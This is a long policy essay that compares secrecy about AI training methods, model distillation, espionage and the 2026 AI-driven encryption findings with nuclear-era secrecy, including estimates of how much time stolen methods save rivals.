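Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much compute was used to train GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, gives the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". That is the highest range on the form, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. OpenAI announced that it had used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but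 the total compute also depends on how long the training run lasted.

The summary names only one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. It gives more detail on synthetic data, which OpenAI generated with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training procedure in a few general sentences. According to the card, the company uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards good results, to teach its models to reason before they answer.

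Anthropic is no more forthcoming. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, with less than one page on training. It mentions a "proprietary mix" of web pages, other datasets and synthetic data, some standard ways of cleaning them, and further training to shape the model's behaviour. *Behold Mythos!*, an outside summary of the earlier Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Google discloses slightly more. It has said that its Gemini 2.5 models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names the company's own chips as the training hardware. The Smyth Report told readers roughly which methods had worked, which these documents seldom do.

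Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have published much more. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size, architecture and training settings, and describes how engineers divided the work among chips. It puts the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. But DeepSeek did not name its data sources, and not every Chinese model is open. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025.

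| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token | Withheld | Withheld |
| Text | 300 billion tokens, sources named | General description | 14.8 trillion tokens, sources not named | Over 10 trillion tokens, one source named | General description |
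| Procedure | Detailed | Outline | Detailed | Outline | Outline |
| Compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld | 2.788 million chip-hours | Over 100,000 chips, time not given | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Published | Withheld | Withheld |

### Publication, new jobs and theft

The most important idea in current language models spread because Google published it. *Attention Is All You Need*, released by Google researchers in June 2017, described the transformer, a design in which a model weighs each word in a passage against the others. OpenAI used the design in its first GPT a year later. The leading companies now publish fewer ideas of this kind, but employees who leave can take unpublished ones with them.

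In June 2025 Meta announced that it had hired researchers from its rivals, including Trapit Bansal, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. OpenAI had listed all three among the foundational contributors to o1, its first reasoning model. California doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so researchers can join a rival immediately. Departing employees may not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but it is hard to see how anyone could stop them from remembering which experiments failed. Other companies had already published ways of training a reasoning model when Meta hired them, so Meta probably gained mostly know-how.

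Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese companies, one of which he founded. Google discovered what he had taken only after he resigned in December 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so he stole information about how to run a large training system more than how to make a particular model. A company may learn of a theft long after it happens, as Google did, and there could be others that nobody has noticed.

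### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results kept improving with more training and more reasoning time. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the data. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, the release proved that the technology was feasible while most of the method stayed secret, though OpenAI had also disclosed its general approach to its rivals.

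DeepSeek announced a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's debut, with its weights and a paper explaining how the model worked. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same competition.

The central procedure is fairly simple. The model answers a mathematics or programming question several times, and a computer program checks which answers are right. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation then compares each answer with the rest of its group. If r is the reward for one answer, its advantage A is

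A = (r − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives 16 answers, and the four right ones earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage A is about 1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

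DeepSeek tested this procedure alone on an experimental version called R1-Zero, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on the competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. For R1, the company added further rounds of training and some worked examples, and the examples made the reasoning easier to read.

The paper also listed two approaches that had failed: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible solutions as a chess or Go program does. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one of these. Knowing about the failures could save a rival months of work, much as Soviet spies had steered Kurchatov away from false leads. But DeepSeek did not release its training data and code, and within days the American company Hugging Face started a public project to reconstruct them.

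DeepSeek's work looks like independent rediscovery, helped by its knowledge from o1 that the approach could succeed. There is no public evidence that it had OpenAI's method, and it had published its optimisation algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had used reinforcement learning without a tree search or step-by-step scoring.

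The main dispute is over whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that it did. In testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Mahmood cites a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI again accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies date DeepSeek's campaigns to collect model outputs to late 2024, before R1 came out, and add that the widely cited cost figure of $5.6 million excludes the cost of that data.

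During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that it had not deliberately copied reasoning from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train V3 contained some text that those models had written. Accounts of whether DeepSeek copied from OpenAI conflict, but the dispute matters less for the method than for the finished model. R1-Zero improved because a program checked its answers, and other researchers soon reproduced the effect on a small scale without using o1. DeepSeek probably worked out the method for itself, but it may still have used American models to improve R1.

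### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. DeepSeek's paper compares this with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced R1. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 47.0 per cent on the mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, while another of the same size scored 72.6 per cent after training on R1's outputs.

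A developer can start training on a new model's answers very soon after the model appears. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a paper by researchers in Shanghai from November 2024, two months after the preview of o1. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model.

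The distillation that American companies object to is on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a broader accusation that the White House made in April. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five of them, as collected in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), with a daily average because the figures cover different periods.

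| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Distillation is a common and generally lawful technique, and Anthropic describes it as legitimate when the owner of the stronger model agrees. The company objects to covert campaigns that rely on fake accounts and stolen payment details.

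The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them. AsiaOne quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers also credit advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position, that distillation can bring large gains where a developer has no training process of its own, but that most of it is fairly routine work such as cleaning up existing data. This account seems the most plausible because it allows for large benefits in some skills without treating the whole model as a copy. The case of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers some evidence on both sides. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the company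 reportedly forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

Distillation passes on abilities without revealing the method behind them. A company that trains on Claude's answers may get a model that writes good programs, but it does not learn how Anthropic taught Claude to write them. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs. Even so, a company that sells access to a model gives its rivals material to train on, whereas a country could not build a bomb just from watching one explode.

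The models can also help their users with the practical work of training. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study new model architectures. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing rival frontier models. It hid the restrictions at first, but Willison (2026) reports that it apologised after protests and made them visible.

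### Can developers stop it?

Anthropic encrypts Claude's full reasoning. It has also limited users' ability to alter earlier parts of a conversation, which it describes as a common way of extracting that reasoning. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. The measures forced some customers to change their software and could block a small share of harmless requests.

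If a 99 per cent cut applied to exchanges, a campaign as big as Alibaba's would still collect about 1.5 million of them. Anthropic's research found that developers could make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had gathered. The remaining exchanges might therefore be enough for some purposes, though probably not for copying a wide range of skills.

Distillers can also move quickly to another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. After Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, as The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports. One company's safeguards protect its own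 outputs, but they do much less to slow a rival that can get similar answers from another company's model.

The three American agencies suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the lag behind the leading models differ because they cover different groups of models. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by between 5 and 22 months, depending on the test. By October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average. Just Security reports that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by about seven months since 2023.

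These figures measure the time between models of similar performance, which may be very different from the time a method stays secret. Suppose a company discovers a method and releases a model based on it h months later. A rival learns the method s months after the discovery and then needs b months to build its own model. The measured lag is s + b − h, so the time for which the method stayed secret is

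s = lag + h − b

With a seven-month lag between the two releases, the method stayed secret for four months if the leader released its model three months after developing the method and the rival took six months to build its own. It stayed secret for 14 months if the leader waited ten months and the rival took three.

For o1, the length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. DeepSeek published its method four months after o1's release, but 14 months after Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later became Strawberry, the code name for o1. The longer figure may be too high, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the method existed in 2023.

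A rival that knows a method may still need a long time to use it if it is short of chips. According to Just Security, the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14 per cent, so part of China's lag may be due to a shortage of chips rather than secrecy. Distillation may shorten the lag even while the method stays secret, because a rival can match a model's test scores without learning how its developer trained it.

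## Can AI laboratories hold back results by agreement?

A company can keep a training method from its competitors without anyone else's consent. Szilard's 1939 scheme was harder to run because rivals had to agree to withhold results. AI developers have tried something similar at least twice, in 2019 with a language model and in 2026 with encryption weaknesses they had found using AI.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company published a paper and the weights of a version about a twelfth the size. It withheld the full model, the training text and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

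Outsiders caught up sooner than that. GPT-2 used a published design, and the paper explained that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made his own version and would release it. Other people in the field talked him out of it, arguing that even if GPT-2 was harmless, releasing a copy would make it harder for laboratories to hold back something dangerous later. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one and estimated that the compute cost about $50,000.

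Several groups had kept quiet for months before a single release made their restraint pointless, much as Joliot's refusal did in 1939. The last eleven weeks of OpenAI's staged release can't have protected much. OpenAI gave other reasons for ending it. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and survey respondents rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the half-size version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is a weak test of what laboratories would do with a dangerous result.

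### The encryption findings of 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, so a faster way of solving one can expose messages, payments and stored records. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

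VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report of 6 December, that the private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough compute. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had advised moving national security systems to post-quantum encryption immediately. In its notice, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use.

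Press accounts differ on whether the research stopped. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement two days later did not announce a pause. It said the companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether all the companies had agreed.

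Reuters reported on 7 December that all three companies had paused their AI cryptography research. The story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources, who said that Google's research had stopped in November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. This is the most specific account, and it does not contradict the joint statement, which did not say whether the companies had paused. They may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing to test what each new model can do. The statement defends such testing as a way to give defenders time.

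### How it compares with Breit's committee

Gregory Breit's committee, which checked American papers on fission before journals printed them, is the closest precedent from the 1940s.

| | Breit's committee, 1940 | Encryption findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | American journals, and so everyone who wrote for them about fission | Anthropic, OpenAI and apparently Google |
| Who decides | A few physicists | The companies, in close consultation with the government |
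| Who gets credit | The author, later, with the original date | The two companies, with no names or exact dates |
| What outsiders notice | Missing papers | Rumours, then official warnings |
| Who stands outside | Physicists in other countries | Foreign AI developers and independent cryptographers |

Breit could restrict publication across a whole field by persuading a few journal editors. Nobody can do that in cryptography, where researchers can post papers online themselves. But AI companies can restrict a research tool as well as the results, by training their models to refuse certain work. Breit had no such control over research tools, since he could not stop a physicist abroad from building a neutron source.

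The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which appeared in late November, looks more like Breit's committee. It consists of 21 cryptographers, serving in a personal capacity, who offer advice on how to disclose a break. Its members work in Singapore and Europe as well as the United States, so it is more international than Breit's committee was. But it cannot control what anybody publishes, and a company can ignore its advice.

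The government had no part in Breit's decisions, but in 2026 it was involved almost from the start. The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work, though Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a 6 December podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. An agency that breaks codes has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, so it is a less neutral judge than a panel of physicists. In this case the NSA did warn the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected.

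Researchers outside the United States could lose credit for their work, and one of Reuters' sources said some of them might also see it classified so that they could no longer read it. Breit's committee at least circulated withheld papers among people working on the subject.

Cryptographers can establish priority without an editor by publishing a hash, a short string of characters computed from a text. Anyone can check the hash once the text comes out, but no one can compute the text from the hash. Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on a different Anthropic result about post-quantum encryption, posted a hash of the unreleased paper's title to prove he knew it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Adding random characters to the title before computing the hash would have prevented this.

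News of that paper had been leaking for days. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote on 27 November in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) that the companies would soon release a major theoretical breakthrough that did not endanger any system in use. He said he could not give details on the record, and that he had also heard worse rumours that he could neither confirm nor dismiss. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi (2026) thinks much of the early alarm came from people misreading an earlier Aaronson post. Some claimed that AI had "cracked" encryption, which was false as far as anyone knows. Otto (2026) also found no public evidence of a practical break in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

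Georgy Flerov had to infer a secret project from the absence of fission papers in journals. In 2026 outsiders learned more, though less reliably, from people who had been told part of the secret. The official warning then confirmed that there was something to find. Breit never had to issue a warning, because the public could not protect itself against fission. Users of encryption can replace it, but they are unlikely to do so quickly unless somebody tells them why.

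### Why cryptographers usually publish

Some months earlier, Aaronson had compared code-breaking with fission in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. Around the start of April 2026, Google announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of encryption. It withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would run, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the circuit exists without revealing it. Aaronson wrote that this made him think of Frisch and Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and did not publish the answer.

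The cryptographers Aaronson most respects pushed back strongly, telling him that their field has decades of experience with this question and that the answer is to publish. They said that perhaps people who still use vulnerable systems should be frightened. Aaronson doubted that Google's secrecy would achieve much, since other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it existed. A reader of his blog recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack without the details, and somebody else worked it out within a week. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson describes how a colleague's arguments moved him towards disclosure. Hackers might eventually use a published circuit, but everyone else would first get a clear warning to change their encryption.

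The cryptographers' rule works best when defenders can act before attackers do. Google's circuit needs a quantum computer that nobody has built, so defenders had time to act. The rule is harder to apply to a weakness that an ordinary computer could exploit, and replacing the encryption does not protect messages that a foreign agency has already copied. Frisch and Peierls had no repair to offer. Publishing their calculation would have revealed to Germany that a bomb was practicable, and it would not have made any city safer.

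Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, accepts that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the outcome, but her view is common in the field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian likewise told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

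VandeHei reports that some in the intelligence agencies have a different worry, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The cases of Klaus Fuchs and Linwei Ding show that such fears are reasonable. A pause would protect against this theft in a way that careful disclosure does not, because a spy cannot steal a weakness the company has not found.

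The disagreement is largely about how soon a rival would find the same result on its own. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would need twelve months to find it, but only three to steal it from an American company. A pause could then delay the rival by nine months. If the laboratory would find it in three months anyway, the pause gains nothing and defenders lose their warning. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind, while Just Security's figure was about seven months.

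Even the longer estimate leaves little time. The dates of the discoveries are secret, but if the companies had made them by the beginning of October 2026, a rival 90 days behind would make them by the end of December, and one seven months behind by the beginning of May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, with the most critical ones earlier, and many other organisations will presumably be slower. The real gap may be longer, because those estimates compare released models, whereas the companies made these discoveries with unreleased ones.

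A pause also makes more sense for research on the older cryptographic systems than for research on the post-quantum ones. Everybody already has to replace the older systems, so finding another flaw in them would add little to the warning. The post-quantum systems are relatively new, which is why the NSA's advice to adopt them at once surprised Schneier. If they have serious flaws, it would be far better to find them before the whole internet depends on them.

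### Findings and training methods

The encryption case concerns discoveries that companies made with AI, so it is weaker evidence about whether they could agree to withhold their training methods. An encryption flaw is fairly specific, and a company can report it to an agency without telling its own customers. A training method, by contrast, may consist of hundreds of small choices, and the company has to use it every day to stay in business.

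The companies' motives are also easier to judge in the encryption case. Anthropic and OpenAI could have gained considerable scientific credit by publishing and had no obvious product to protect, so concern about harm, together with the government's wishes, seems the most likely explanation. When OpenAI withheld the training details of GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety, and withholding them served both aims. In 1939, commercial interest encouraged Joliot to publish, because he needed to attract money for nuclear power. AI companies should therefore find it easier than the physicists did to withhold results, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they are doing so for safety.

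If a company says when or under what conditions it will publish, that is partial evidence that it is withholding results to prevent harm rather than to protect its profits. Breit expected to print the withheld papers eventually, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 within the year. A company that wanted only to prevent harm might also share a dangerous method in confidence with a competitor's safety researchers, which a company guarding its profits would be reluctant to do.

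## Would secrecy about training methods buy time for safety?

Some people argue that if the leading AI developers kept their training methods secret, they would have time to make their systems safe before rivals caught up, and many of them cite the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some borrow its vocabulary. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that rival countries might hold back if each could wreck the other's AI infrastructure. Other works use nuclear history as a warning, often citing the failure of the Baruch Plan. Nuclear history also inspires bold proposals. An international monopoly on AI chips, for example, sounds less far-fetched because American officials once proposed one for atomic energy.

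Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology developed mainly by private companies, whereas the bomb was a weapon built by governments. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't closely alike, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too. This is convincing when the comparison is used as a source of vocabulary or bold proposals. But anyone who cites the bomb to show that secrecy gains time is predicting that the same policy would have a similar effect for AI. Whether it would depends on how easily AI methods leak and how much else a rival needs once it has them.

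### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought thieves would gain little from the weights of existing models. But he argued that companies were already developing the methods that would produce much more powerful models, and that a rival who stole those methods could use them for years. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security.

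He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so several years of secrets might be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese developers' computing costs about threefold.

Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could spend an extra six months on safety research at a critical stage if it led by one or two years, but would have to race if it led by only one or two months. He accepted that security slows research, and that a company that slowed by 10 per cent might fall behind its competitors. But he thought the country would do better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to let a rival steal everything.

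He also thought companies could keep their methods secret, since perhaps only a few dozen people at each need to know the details of a particular breakthrough. Trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider having the US government classify AI research much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. They write that if chips are the fissile material of the future, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science." They suggest that the Act's secrecy may have helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists, though the difficulty of making fissile material is at least as good an explanation. They call classification a sound policy but expect it to be hard to defend in court, because the First Amendment probably protects AI research. The government would therefore have to show that publishing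 the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A similar question arose in the *Progressive* case of 1979, but the government dropped its claim before the appeal judges could rule.

Both works cite the graphite measurement that Fermi withheld in 1940. Aschenbrenner writes that withholding it led Germany to choose heavy water, a mistake that "ultimately doomed" its project. The wartime reports that Park and colleagues examined don't support this, since the German army still rejected graphite after learning that its own measurement was probably wrong.

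Events since 2024 have given Aschenbrenner mixed support. He was right that security was poor. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in 2026, had avoided detection by pasting files into Apple Notes and saving them as PDFs. But Aschenbrenner also expected China to be stuck without the next breakthrough, which he thought might involve reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1 three months later, and DeepSeek matched it within another four months, apparently by working out the method itself, which better security at OpenAI would not have prevented.

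### Ord's argument that safety cannot wait

Ord drew a different lesson from the Manhattan Project, arguing that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. Rivals would then be only just behind, leaving almost no time for safety. He therefore rejected the suggestion that developers should make AI more powerful first and work out how to control it just before it reached general intelligence. He argued that researchers need to work on safety and capabilities at the same time.

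The wartime leaks fit this range. British scientists finished their report on the bomb in July 1941, and John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary in September. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and Soviet intelligence learned of its value for a bomb in March 1943.

Ord himself raised the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, perhaps because of unusual circumstances. But the other powers hardly tried. Britain and the United States were partners, and they did surprisingly little spying even on Germany. Germany and Japan apparently achieved little, though there is not much evidence about their efforts. So there was one serious attempt at atomic espionage during the war, and it succeeded. One case is a very small sample, but it gives no reason to think that such attempts usually fail.

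The Soviet Union could also recruit people who believed in communism. Ord cites an estimate that about 150 people at Cambridge University belonged to communist cells. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and offers of payment disgusted some spies. China probably has no comparable following among American AI researchers, though Ord suggests that a belief in open technology might motivate some people to leak. Ambition could also motivate them. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance had emailed offers of senior jobs to nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. AI researchers can openly join a foreign competitor and bring a good deal of know-how with them, whereas Los Alamos physicists could not openly go to work in Moscow.

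Soviet spying was also easier because the Soviet Union was an ally. The United States was sending it large amounts of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officials called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease goods. A spy could believe he was helping an ally against Germany. Someone spying for China today would find it harder to believe they were helping an ally, and employers have more reason to be suspicious. But American companies sell access to their models, and Chinese developers have collected millions of the models' answers.

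These differences partly cancel out, so two months to two years seems a reasonable guess for AI too. Simple ideas may leak even faster. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that experts warn an idea as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

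Ord's claim that rivals would be only just behind is the weaker part of his argument. The Soviet Union learned most of the important ideas within two years, but it tested its bomb 49 months after the Americans because it was short of uranium. A leak would bring an AI rival close to the leader only if the rival already had almost everything else it needed.

### When does a stolen method save time?

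The calculation for Soviet espionage, in which a bomb is ready at the later of two dates, also works for AI with compute in place of fissile material. Suppose a rival would discover a training method after D months and will have enough compute to use it after C months. If theft brings the method forward by d months, then

time saved = max(D, C) − max(D − d, C)

The table uses invented numbers. The rival would need 24 months to discover the method, but can steal it in three.

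| Rival has enough compute after | Model ready without theft | Model ready with theft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 months | 36 months | none |
| 18 months | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 24 months | 3 months | 21 months |

In the first row, the rival resembles Igor Kurchatov in 1943, who had excellent intelligence reports but hardly any uranium, so keeping the method secret gains no time. In the last row, the rival has the chips and lacks only the method, so secrecy gains nearly two years.

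The time gained from secrecy also depends on how quickly the rival could have discovered the method on its own. DeepSeek had enough chips to train R1. If it had stolen OpenAI's method on the day of the o1 preview, it could have saved at most about four months. A theft in 2023, when OpenAI was reportedly already working on the idea, might have saved much more time.

This version of the calculation treats the amount of compute as fixed, but better training methods reduce it. A stolen bomb design did little to reduce the amount of uranium Kurchatov needed. If a stolen AI method cuts the compute requirement by a factor f, and the rival's compute grows by a factor g each year, the rival can train the model sooner by

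years saved = log f ÷ log g

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year. They put the growth in compute for training the leading models at about fivefold a year. The next table applies the formula to a rival that keeps up with this growth and to one whose compute only doubles each year. The doubling and the larger savings in compute are illustrative, and those savings match Aschenbrenner's estimates.

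| Stolen methods reduce the compute needed | Time saved if the rival's compute grows fivefold a year | Time saved if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 80 months |

A shortage of chips therefore makes this kind of method more valuable to a thief, whereas a shortage of uranium made a bomb design less useful. This is a strong point in Aschenbrenner's favour. If export controls slow the growth of China's compute, each efficient method that leaks saves Chinese developers more time. The United States has about five times as much high-end AI compute as China. If methods improve threefold each year, about 18 months of improvements would offset that difference on paper. The comparison is rough because countries don't use all their chips to train a single model.

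The figures in the table are upper limits, because the rival may discover the same methods while it waits for chips. Suppose it needs 25 times its present compute, which takes 24 months at fivefold annual growth. Methods that cut the requirement to a fifth would reduce the wait to 12 months. But if the rival would have found those methods within a year anyway, stealing them saves no time, because it would still have to wait 12 months for the chips. If it would have found them after 18 months, stealing them saves six months.

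A thief also needs data and skilled engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, although the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million. A small company that stole DeepSeek's methods could not have repeated its work for $5.6 million, but it might still sell the methods to someone with the resources to do so.

### Stolen weights

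Anyone who steals a model's weights avoids both delays, because the method and the compute have already gone into the finished system. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but running a few copies takes far fewer than training it did, although running thousands at once takes a great many. Hatz notes that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through its hardware, accept that this limits the comparison between chips and uranium. Controls on training hardware can't recover weights that have already spread. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

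Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could use it to develop better models, and the American lead would vanish. That would be much worse for the United States than losing one method. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen methods can be more valuable than a stolen model in the long run, because a developer can use them in successive generations of models. A model's weights may also reveal some of the methods used to develop it.

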